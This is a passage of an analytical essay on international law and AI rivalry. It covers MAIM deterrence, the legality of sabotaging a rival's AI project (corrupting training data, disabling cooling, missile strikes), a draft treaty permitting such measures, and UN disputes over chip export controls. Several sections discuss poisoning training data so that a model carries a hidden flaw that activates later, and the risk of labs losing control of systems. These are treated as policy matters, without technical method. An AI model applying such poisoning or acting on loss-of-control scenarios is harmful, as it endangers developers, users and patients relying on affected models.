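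1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could invent weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals, perhaps even overcoming their nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the system instead, its rivals would be in danger anyway.
2. Rivals can see such a project coming, because it needs enormous data centres and because spies can get into most AI companies.
3. Rivals can disable the project fairly easily, by hacking it, recruiting insiders or, at worst, bombing it.
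4. Governments that understand this will not make a bid for dominance, because they expect a rival to disable the project before it succeeds.

The fear of sudden dominance comes mainly from what "Superintelligence Strategy" calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research completely and build their own successors. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overlap and bottlenecks left only a tenfold gain in speed, a decade of progress would take a year, and a lead of a few months could become too large to close.

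A government might try to protect its AI project by building its data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Saboteurs could also attack during the years of construction.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Each step is more likely than not, but multiplying the estimates gives only about a 25 per cent chance that all three hold. The estimates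 are Delaney's own judgement, and he treats the steps as largely independent, though he concedes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks in order of escalation. The first step is spying on a developer's staff and buildings. The second is covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. They also put the theft of model weights at this step, since it lets the thief catch up. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply come next, followed by physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

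Others have taken the more escalatory options more seriously. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described a report by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security under President Obama. Stokes wanted the United States to start preparing drills in response to Chinese AI development, and raised the possibility of strikes on Chinese data centres.

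The MAIM paper proposes several measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell each other in advance which projects they would attack and how far they would go. They would build large data centres far from cities, keep chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, and let inspectors confirm that a site runs only consumer services. AI systems might do some of the inspections and report their conclusions without revealing trade secrets. The paper also recommends developing better cyberweapons, so that no government has to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles.

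MAIM's most awkward proposal is that governments should agree not to fortify their AI projects. It is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. But a laboratory that leaves itself open to Chinese saboteurs is also open to Chinese thieves and to criminals. Delaney therefore writes that people who favour MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. That position contradicts the UN norm that states should protect their own critical infrastructure, and nearly everything American officials have said about guarding model weights.

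### Corn and Jensen on corrupted data

Before the term MAIM was coined, two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, asked in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They did not advocate doing so.

They think that corrupting data is unlikely to count as a use of force. In their view, whether it is prohibited intervention depends on the saboteur's aim. If the United States meant to dictate China's actions, or take away a choice that belongs to China, the operation could be coercive. A precise operation that only slowed Chinese research might not be. They find no rule against cyber sabotage as such, just as there is none against spying, and conclude that a carefully designed operation could be legal.

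Corn and Jensen add that states have long sabotaged each other in peacetime. Their examples include the Black Tom explosion of 1916, when German agents blew up munitions in New York harbour while the United States was still neutral. But saboteurs usually deny it, so the practice is weak evidence of what states think the law allows. Germany denied responsibility for Black Tom for two decades, until a claims commission ruled against it in 1939.

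Corn and Jensen's argument works best for sabotage that goes unnoticed, but sabotage can deter a state only if that state knows about it. If a government lets a rival know that it will keep ruining the rival's training runs until the rival gives up superintelligence, it is using pressure to force a decision that international law leaves to the other state. That is about as clear a case of coercion as cyber operations offer. MAIM therefore depends on the kind of sabotage that Corn and Jensen have the most trouble defending.

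Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threatening force as well as using it. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would be. A government that openly threatened to bomb a rival's data centre would therefore break the Charter even if it never attacked, unless self-defence would justify the strike.

### Sovereignty and Stuxnet

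Corn and Jensen's conclusion also assumes that sovereignty is not a binding rule in cyberspace, or that a light operation would not breach it. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) places Japan and most Western governments in a middle camp between France and Britain. Governments in this camp accept the rule but find a breach only if an operation has some effect, such as physical damage, lost function or interference with the work of government. The United States avoids taking a position.

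Corrupted data is hardest to address under the middle camp's rule, because a model with a hidden flaw can behave normally for months until something triggers it, and the victim cannot show a loss of function until the harm is done. Kurosaki thinks the French rule fits better because it treats entry itself as the breach. But that rule may not cover someone who plants bad data on the open web, since that person may not have entered anyone's network. Much of the data behind major models comes from the open web, and Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have corrupted parts of those models' datasets for as little as $60.

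Kurosaki believes customary law is moving towards the French position, partly because governments now treat training data and model weights as security assets. In his view, the United States has the same problem as Britain, since it remains free to tamper with Chinese models but has no clear legal complaint when China tampers with American ones. However, his evidence of a trend is mostly official statements, and the states best able to interfere with foreign networks still do it.

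The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure would cover data centres in countries that designate them as critical, as Britain did in 2024. But the norm prohibits only activity that already breaches international law, so it cannot be used to determine whether an act of sabotage was lawful.

The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to covert sabotage of AI. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It probably destroyed about a thousand of them while showing the operators normal readings. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has admitted responsibility.

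The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) classified Stuxnet as a use of force, and some of its experts considered it an armed attack. Corn and Jensen point out that no state has publicly said the same. This silence is only weak evidence that such attacks are legal, because Iran may not have wanted to advertise the damage and the attackers never claimed a right to cause it. If Stuxnet was a use of force because it caused physical destruction, the precedent has little bearing on sabotage that only corrupts data.

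### Would the danger excuse it?

A government that expected a rival's project to end in domination or disaster might accept that sabotage normally breaks the law but invoke one of three excuses.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state threatening to sabotage a rival's project is defending itself, because pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. Sabotage limited to the dangerous project might well satisfy the requirement of proportionality. But self-defence also requires an armed attack, or at least an imminent one.

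The traditional test of imminence comes from letters between the American and British governments about the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces burned in 1837. Under this test, the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some governments, including Britain's, now also ask whether a state would get another chance to stop the attack. That helps a saboteur a little, because the saboteur could argue that it would be too late to act once a superintelligence existed. But even the looser test applies only if somebody is preparing to attack. Building a powerful model is not an attack, any more than building up an army is, and Corn and Jensen consider Chinese AI development extremely unlikely to count as one. If the fear is that a laboratory will lose control of its system, there is no attacker.

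Earlier strikes on weapons programmes give limited support for sabotaging a rival's AI projects. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, saying Iraq would use it to make bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. When Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, most Western governments did not condemn them, which may mean the rule against such strikes is loosening. Still, a reactor or an enrichment plant is much closer to a recognisable weapon than an AI training run is.

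Countermeasures require an earlier breach of international law by the target, and a state that trains a powerful model has usually committed none. It would have done so if it had broken a treaty promise to stop training, or had started the sabotage itself. A more ambitious argument relies on the duty to prevent serious harm across borders, which courts have developed mainly for pollution. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities extend that duty to activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm. A state that let a laboratory run a dangerous system without proper precautions might then be in breach before anything went wrong.

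No court has applied this duty to AI. A state that sabotaged a rival's project would have to prove that the rival was careless as well as that the project was dangerous. It would also have to ask the rival to comply before acting, avoid force, and choose a reversible measure where possible. Interrupting a training run for a week might meet these conditions, but secretly corrupting a model almost certainly would not.

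The plea of necessity best fits sabotage meant to prevent an accident, because it does not require the rival to have attacked or breached an obligation. In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall and leaked oil. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil off, and no government protested. A state could make a similar case for stopping a runaway AI project.

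A state pleading necessity could easily show that an essential interest was at stake, but showing a "grave and imminent peril" would be harder. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that ecological dangers justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube. The Court said that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain, but that a merely possible one is not enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts see around a 10 per cent chance that future AI will cause human extinction. That would be an appalling risk to accept, but extinction would still be far from certain.

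The saboteur would also have to show that it had no other way to avert the danger and that it was not seriously harming an essential interest of the target. The first is difficult to show while negotiation and sanctions remain untried. A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the situation, which is a problem for the United States and China because both are racing to build more powerful systems. A country outside the race would have a better claim but probably less ability to carry out sabotage. Necessity cannot excuse the use of force, because the ban on force is a peremptory norm.

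### One data centre, three attacks

Suppose State A learns that a laboratory in State B is about to hand its research over entirely to AI systems. The laboratory trains its models in one large data centre, which also runs software for hospitals and shops. B has refused A's request to stop the project. A could corrupt the training data, disable the cooling system or fire a missile at the data centre.

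| Question | Corrupted data | Disabled cooling | Missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it force? | Very unlikely | Yes, if it destroys equipment or injures people | Yes |
| Is it intervention? | Yes, if A is pressing B to stop; doubtful if A only wants delay | Probably | Yes |
| Does it breach sovereignty? | Yes for France, if A entered a network; unclear for most others | Yes, for states that accept the rule | Yes |
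| How may B reply? | Retorsion; countermeasures if B can show a breach | Countermeasures; self-defence only if the damage is grave | Self-defence |

Corrupting the data carries the least legal risk for A, but it may not be the safest choice. Bad data could make the new system less predictable, which is a problem if A is worried that nobody will be able to control it. B might also unknowingly release the flawed model, and a hospital might rely on it. If A could foresee that patients would die, A would find it much harder to argue that the operation was not a use of force.

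The legality of disabling the cooling system depends partly on luck. If the chips detect the heat and shut themselves down, the laboratory loses a few days. Most Western governments consider such a temporary loss of function enough to breach sovereignty, and Britain would probably call it coercive. If the safety systems fail and thousands of chips burn out, A has done something much like Stuxnet. The hospitals lose their software either way. A cannot be sure beforehand which outcome it will cause, and B may respond to the worse one.

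A missile strike would start an armed conflict between A and B, and the law of war would then govern what A may hit. When Iran struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early 2026, Just Security concluded that the bombardment had "undeniably initiated" an armed conflict with those two states. According to UNIDIR's *Clouds of war*, a data centre with mixed uses can be a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. That would be hard to show for a laboratory whose model might one day help B's army. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) judges that the Iranian attacks were likely war crimes. Even if A chose a target that the law of war allows, it could still have broken the UN Charter by attacking at all.

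### Would the threat work?

Many of MAIM's critics accept that superintelligence is dangerous but doubt that sabotage would deter anyone from building it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting chips and data centres is a poor guide to progress, since better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could miss a breakthrough, or mistakenly attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. If each side knows that the other might panic, each has a reason to strike first. Scher and Thiergart also warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that secret data centres may be hard to detect, and recommend tracking chips from the factory instead.

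Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that a frightened government would consider attacking even without MAIM, and that MAIM at least provides inspections and agreed warnings. That is a fair point, but inspections reduce the danger only if governments accept them. Until they do, a doctrine under which sabotage is the expected response makes every intelligence mistake more dangerous.

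Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that MAIM has no clear red line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a government could keep advancing without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries about the opposite case, in which a recursion takes only days or weeks and a red line is useless because nobody has time to respond.

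Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a usable line is a fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human help, which by most projections would take months or years to produce a superintelligence. They add that vague threats can deter. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a state knows whether it is attacking a power grid, while a laboratory that automates a little more of its research each month may cross a line it did not know was there.

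Escalation is the most serious worry. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might reasonably decide that living with American superintelligence was better than risking nuclear retaliation, in which case its threat of sabotage would not be credible. Improved security could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone.

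Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state would start with mild interference and escalate only if its rival ignored it, so early attacks would serve as warnings. They think the alternative is worse, because a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of slowing its rivals. Their reply depends on the target recognizing a mild attack as a warning, but the target may not notice a covert attack, or may take an open one as the start of something larger.

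The damage from sabotage might also be temporary, since developers can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. Iran, for example, replaced its broken centrifuges and later installed many more. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND add that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt.

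Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage does not have to stop a project to be useful. A determined rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also believe that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They make a reasonable case for sabotage as a way to delay a rival, but they concede much of the original claim. The 2025 paper described a standoff in which nobody dares to try, whereas their response allows for a race that continues under repeated attack.

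### A treaty that permits sabotage

The objections to MAIM would be somewhat weaker if the main powers agreed on when sabotage was acceptable. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty along these lines in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a level that several existing models had already passed, and monitored runs above 10²². Members would report their chips and admit inspectors.

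The draft has different rules for countries that have not joined. Under Article I, each party "assists, or does not impede" reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence there. Under Article XII, those measures may, as a last resort, range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes. A state that took such action would have to explain it publicly, limit it to the dangerous project and stop once the danger had passed. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. A country that withdrew from the treaty would remain a possible target.

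Much of this could be lawful between members of the treaty, because a state that consents to interference on its territory cannot complain about it afterwards. The treaty would change very little for non-members, which would keep all their rights, including the right not to be attacked. The draft cites self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but states cannot widen that right by agreeing among themselves that a technology threatens everyone. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, including Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran, do not establish that such attacks are legal either.

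The wording of Article I affects whether a party would share responsibility for an illegal strike. A state that knowingly assists another's unlawful act is itself responsible, so a party that supplied intelligence for such a strike would share responsibility. A party that merely stood aside would be at less legal risk, although states also have a duty to cooperate in ending serious breaches of peremptory norms.

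The coalition could avoid these difficulties by going to the Security Council, which can authorise force against a threat to peace. The draft lists an appeal to the Security Council as one of several steps before military action. If the United States and China agreed, only the other three permanent members could veto a mandate, and a mandate would do more for the treaty's legality than anything in Article XII. The draft also favours its two founders, the United States and China. They would be the first members of the Executive Council, which must agree by consensus to inspect a suspected site, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

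### Reassurance and non-interference

A state that leads in AI could try to remove its rivals' motive for sabotage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or offer "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that make aggression difficult or impossible. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

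They acknowledge several obstacles. Breaking a promise might seriously harm a government today but do it little harm once it has gained overwhelming power. The next president may not share the intentions of the one who made the promise, and American voters might not punish a leader for deceiving a foreign adversary. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence at all.

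Patell and Guest reply that complete trust may be unnecessary. A rival is unlikely to be certain that AI can deliver total dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that it would use it aggressively. Given that doubt, modest reassurance might be enough to make war seem the worse option, and it might have to last only until the rival caught up. This argument is persuasive for fears of conquest, but it doesn't address the fear that a laboratory will lose control of its system, because a promise to behave well means little if the AI is not following orders. To ease that fear, rivals would need to see the laboratory's safety precautions in addition to hearing its government's assurances.

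The simplest alternative would be for two governments to promise not to interfere with each other's AI infrastructure. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement in 1988 not to damage each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, through several military crises. Two governments could do the same with their largest data centres and the power stations that supply them.

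A broad promise of this kind would favour the country in the lead, and it would protect reckless projects as fully as careful ones. China might hesitate to give up a means of slowing the United States, although it also has data centres to protect. Compliance would also be hard to check. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe, so a saboteur could disguise its work as a bug, and a state that mistook an ordinary bug for sabotage could start a dispute.

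A narrower promise has better prospects. It would ban damage to data centres and tampering with models or their training data, but allow spying, so each government could still watch for a dangerous project. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did something similar by forbidding each side to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. Governments would give up little that international law clearly allows, apart from the quiet corruption of data that Corn and Jensen defend. The promise could also let either side suspend protection for a site whose owner refused inspection after a specific warning, but only to take measures short of force.

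## Proposals at the United Nations and the dispute over technological exclusion

Governments complain far more often about others refusing them chips, models and know-how than about sabotage of their AI projects. International law has no general rule against such refusals, and since 2023 China has sought support for one. Other governments have agreed to help poorer countries use AI but have not adopted the clauses China aimed at American export controls.

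### China's 2023 initiative

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. Global Times linked the two at the time. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, circulated the initiative's text to other UN members in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023).

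Much of China's initiative could have come from any government, including its calls for human control over AI, protection of personal data and action against misuse by terrorists. China also wrote that all countries, whatever their size or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". At the UN, a unilateral coercive measure usually means a sanction or trade restriction that the Security Council has not authorised, though UN members have never agreed on a definition.

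An equal right to develop AI adds little to existing law, because the rule of non-intervention already leaves that choice to each state. A right to buy other countries' chips would be new, since customary law lets a state stop trading with another at will. China did not openly claim such a right, but its objection to monopolies and barriers is hard to justify without a similar one.

ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* interprets these clauses as an effort to protect China's access to AI. The timing supports this interpretation, but the idea was not China's alone. A month earlier, at a summit in Havana, the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries, had rejected technological monopolies that hold back poorer countries.

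Support is weaker when a text directly addresses export controls. In December 2021 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, which expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. It passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Many developing countries evidently had doubts, perhaps because export controls also keep weapons technology from their neighbours.

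### What the General Assembly accepted

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building, meaning the training, money and equipment that countries need to use and develop AI. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports over 140 sponsors, and Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) mentions four rounds of consultations.

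The UN General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is much milder than the initiative. It replaces "equal rights" with "equal opportunities", which states should enjoy "while respecting intellectual property rights". Technology transfer is to take place "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner can refuse. The resolution also replaces the objections to exclusive groups, monopolies and unilateral coercive measures with a concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development. The United States could easily accept this wording because it considers its controls lawful.

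China got one clause it can use against the chip controls. The General Assembly resolution called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and a licensing system that singles out China is hard to call non-discriminatory. But the resolution isn't binding, and it covers only the non-military domain. The United States justifies its controls by the military uses of chips, so it can argue that the clause doesn't apply.

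The two texts do not show whether China dropped its stronger clauses in the negotiations or never proposed them. Either way, it chose a broad consensus over a contested vote. According to AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), an American-led resolution of March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI had already supported narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. Washington therefore gave up little by backing the Chinese resolution. After the July resolution passed, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its help. He also strongly criticised a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI.

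### The action plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's next major text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (July 2025), was also cautious. It called on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and allow the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". The plan does not mention coercive measures or define "non-sensitive", so each government can exempt whatever it considers sensitive. Premier Li Qiang was less restrained in his speech at the conference where the plan was released. He warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

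Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African states and 12 Asian states, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University (2026) also lists Georgia and Tanzania as signatories. None of the signatories named in these accounts belongs to the G7 or the European Union.

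By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had been the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was not yet fully operating.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO's purpose as promoting cooperation and steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a regional communications body to which six of the members belong, gives more detail in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), which lists common technical standards, compatible systems and support for open-source software. Neither summary mentions a duty to supply other members or to refrain from restricting exports to them. WAICO could still affect access, because countries that adopt Chinese standards may find Chinese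 chips and models easier to use.

| Text | On access | On exclusion | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | "Equal rights" to develop and use AI | Opposes exclusive groups, monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | China |
| General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | "Equal opportunities"; technology transfer on agreed terms | Concern about actions that break international law | UN members, without a vote |
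| Action plan, July 2025 | Open flow of "non-sensitive" technology | Calls for fewer technology barriers | China |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Cooperation and fair development | No clause in the official summary | 38 signatories by November |

The day after the signing, Xi (2026) returned to the subject of exclusion in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. He urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and said that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". This complaint is narrower than his 2023 one. He objects to how far governments stretch the idea of national security, which implies that security can justify some restrictions.

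Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Divided equally among the G77 countries, the training places come to seven or eight per country each year.

### The votes on unilateral coercive measures

The General Assembly condemns unilateral coercive measures every year in a resolution on human rights. The resolution urges states to stop unilateral measures that are "not in accordance with international law", especially coercive ones that affect trade and extend beyond the borders of the state imposing them. More than 110 states usually vote in favour, most of them developing countries, along with China and Russia. About 50 vote against, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU's members. In June 2025 the Assembly made 4 December an international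 day against such measures, by 116 votes to 51.

These votes have not settled the law, though China's supporters can cite the large majorities as evidence of a customary rule. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered the Assembly's repeated resolutions calling the use of those weapons illegal. It found that they fell short of showing that states in general accepted such a rule, because many states had voted against them or abstained. Most of the governments that impose sanctions oppose the resolutions condemning them, so the practice continues. Some supporters of the resolutions also use economic pressure, as China has against Japan.

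The wording is also circular, because a government that believes its sanctions are lawful can say that a ban on unlawful measures does not affect them. The 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which the Assembly adopted without a vote, is a better basis for a rule. It forbids economic measures that coerce another state into giving up the free exercise of its sovereign rights. But a complaining state would still have to prove coercion, and the dispute over the chip controls began with the question of whether they are coercive.

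The yearly vote on the American embargo against Cuba shows where agreement might be possible. In October 2025 the Assembly called for an end to the embargo by 165 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Most EU governments oppose the general resolution on coercive measures but voted for this one, partly because American law penalises European companies for dealing with Cuba. Many Western governments defend a state's right to stop its own trade but object when it tries to stop trade by their companies. A norm on AI that dealt only with restrictions on foreign companies might attract some of these governments. It would cover American rules on chips made in Taiwan and Chinese rules on magnets made in Germany, but each country could still decide what its own factories sell.

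### The American position

The United States does not accept that withholding technology from a rival is wrong, and it prefers to share AI with willing partners. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration offered to export American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The plan also said that partners should adopt American export controls and not sell China what American companies may not. It proposed tariffs and wider use of the foreign direct product rule against countries that made such sales. It accused international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and promised to counter Chinese influence in them.

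Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, applies this approach to supply chains for minerals, chips, energy and data centres. The first countries to sign its declaration alongside the United States included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. They want to reduce "coercive dependencies", chiefly on China. The declaration is not a treaty, and members may still trade with China. China could reasonably call it an exclusive group. WAICO also brings together a limited circle of countries under one leading power, but it is formally open to anyone who wants to join.

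Congress may go further. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced the MATCH Act, which would align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The analysis also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the United States would put "U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". This ambition to set other countries' standards is hard to reconcile with the argument that American policy is only meant to protect security.

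EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He acknowledged, however, that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, which they have pursued in bilateral talks.

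The American case has some force. A universal right to advanced chips would oblige a government to strengthen armed forces it might one day have to fight, and rules negotiated among nearly 200 states would change more slowly than the technology. But the United States could oppose global regulation and still accept some limits on exclusion. It already accepts one at the World Trade Organization, where it invokes a security exception to the rule against export restrictions and does not deny that the rule exists.

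The United States can also say that it has not shut China out completely. Fudan University cites a Reuters report from May 2026 that the Commerce Department had let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. None had arrived by late May. Trump said that China had chosen not to buy them because it wanted to develop its own. The Fudan analysis attributes the lack of deliveries to the American conditions, which gave Washington a share of the revenue and routed the chips through the United States for testing, where China feared tampering. China therefore objects partly to the American terms of access, and an agreed right to buy would not remove that objection unless states also agreed on what a seller may demand.

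### What other states want

Most countries will never build a frontier model or an advanced chip plant, so they depend on others however the dispute ends. Their governments have mostly asked for computing power, training, money and a say in decisions. In Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a plan for a $60 billion AI fund. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan welcomed WAICO as a potential leading institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

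India has worked with both sides. In February 2026 it hosted an AI summit. The summit's declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) says that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits, and it lists broader access among its aims. The United States and China both endorsed it. The next day India joined Pax Silica. A large developing country can evidently want both wider sharing of AI's benefits and a privileged place in an American supply chain.

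Some American allies also worry about dependence. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada said at Davos in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). This is an argument for building alternatives, and a rule that preserved access to American or Chinese suppliers would only partly address the concern.

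Joining a coalition does not guarantee access either. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, and Brazil and Indonesia helped to found WAICO, yet all three are among the countries for which the United States began requiring chip licences in November 2026. Their clearest common interest is predictable treatment. A data centre takes years to plan, and an operator in Jakarta needs to know whether it can still buy chips when the building is finished.

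The General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 that could take up these concerns. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise evidence but may not prescribe policy. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others, and its agenda includes open models and developing countries' lack of skills and computing power. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, but the panel could still show who lacks access and why, which would help governments judge claims that a particular restriction does little harm.

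The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has spoken more directly than either body's mandate allows. At WAICO's launch he said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026) reports that he also called open source important for spreading AI's abilities and praised China's experience with it. Open models help countries that cannot pay for closed ones, but running them takes chips, so they only partly make up for a refusal to sell hardware.

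### When the critic restricts its own exports

China's proposed norm can be tested against its own conduct. On 17 July 2026 several Chinese government departments issued a plan to promote open-source AI and improve access to computing power (Shanghai government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). That same month the commerce ministry was discussing limits on foreign downloads of Chinese models, and in October it proposed export licences for the largest ones.

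Taken literally, the 2023 initiative's objections apply to some of China's own controls. China's slow licensing of rare earths disrupts the AI supply chain through something close to a technological monopoly, and its suspended rules on foreign-made goods would have disrupted it more.

China could reply that its controls protect security, respond to American restrictions, or cover only sensitive technology. The United States could defend its chip controls on grounds of security and sensitivity, and could call any new restriction it adopts after a Chinese one a response. A norm with all three exceptions would permit nearly every restriction that either government now imposes.

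China's inconsistency does not make the norm a bad idea. A government may sincerely want a general limit and still refuse to give up its own measures while others keep theirs. But other states have little reason to believe China would accept a limit on itself until it says which of its own measures it would have to end.

A usable norm would have to set conditions that apply to every exporter. It might require governments to publish their grounds for refusing a licence, give civilian buyers a realistic way to obtain one, and keep unrelated political or commercial demands out of licensing. The American chip controls have published thresholds, but the near-total refusal of licences would break the second condition and the revenue-sharing deal would break the third. China's draft rules for models would mostly meet these conditions, but its controls on Japan would break the third because they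 are tied to remarks about Taiwan.

Importing countries would gain most from such conditions. The United States and China would both lose bargaining power, and neither has shown any interest in the conditions. Since the norm would not be binding, states could respond to a violation alone only with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful measures.

### When a model is too dangerous to share

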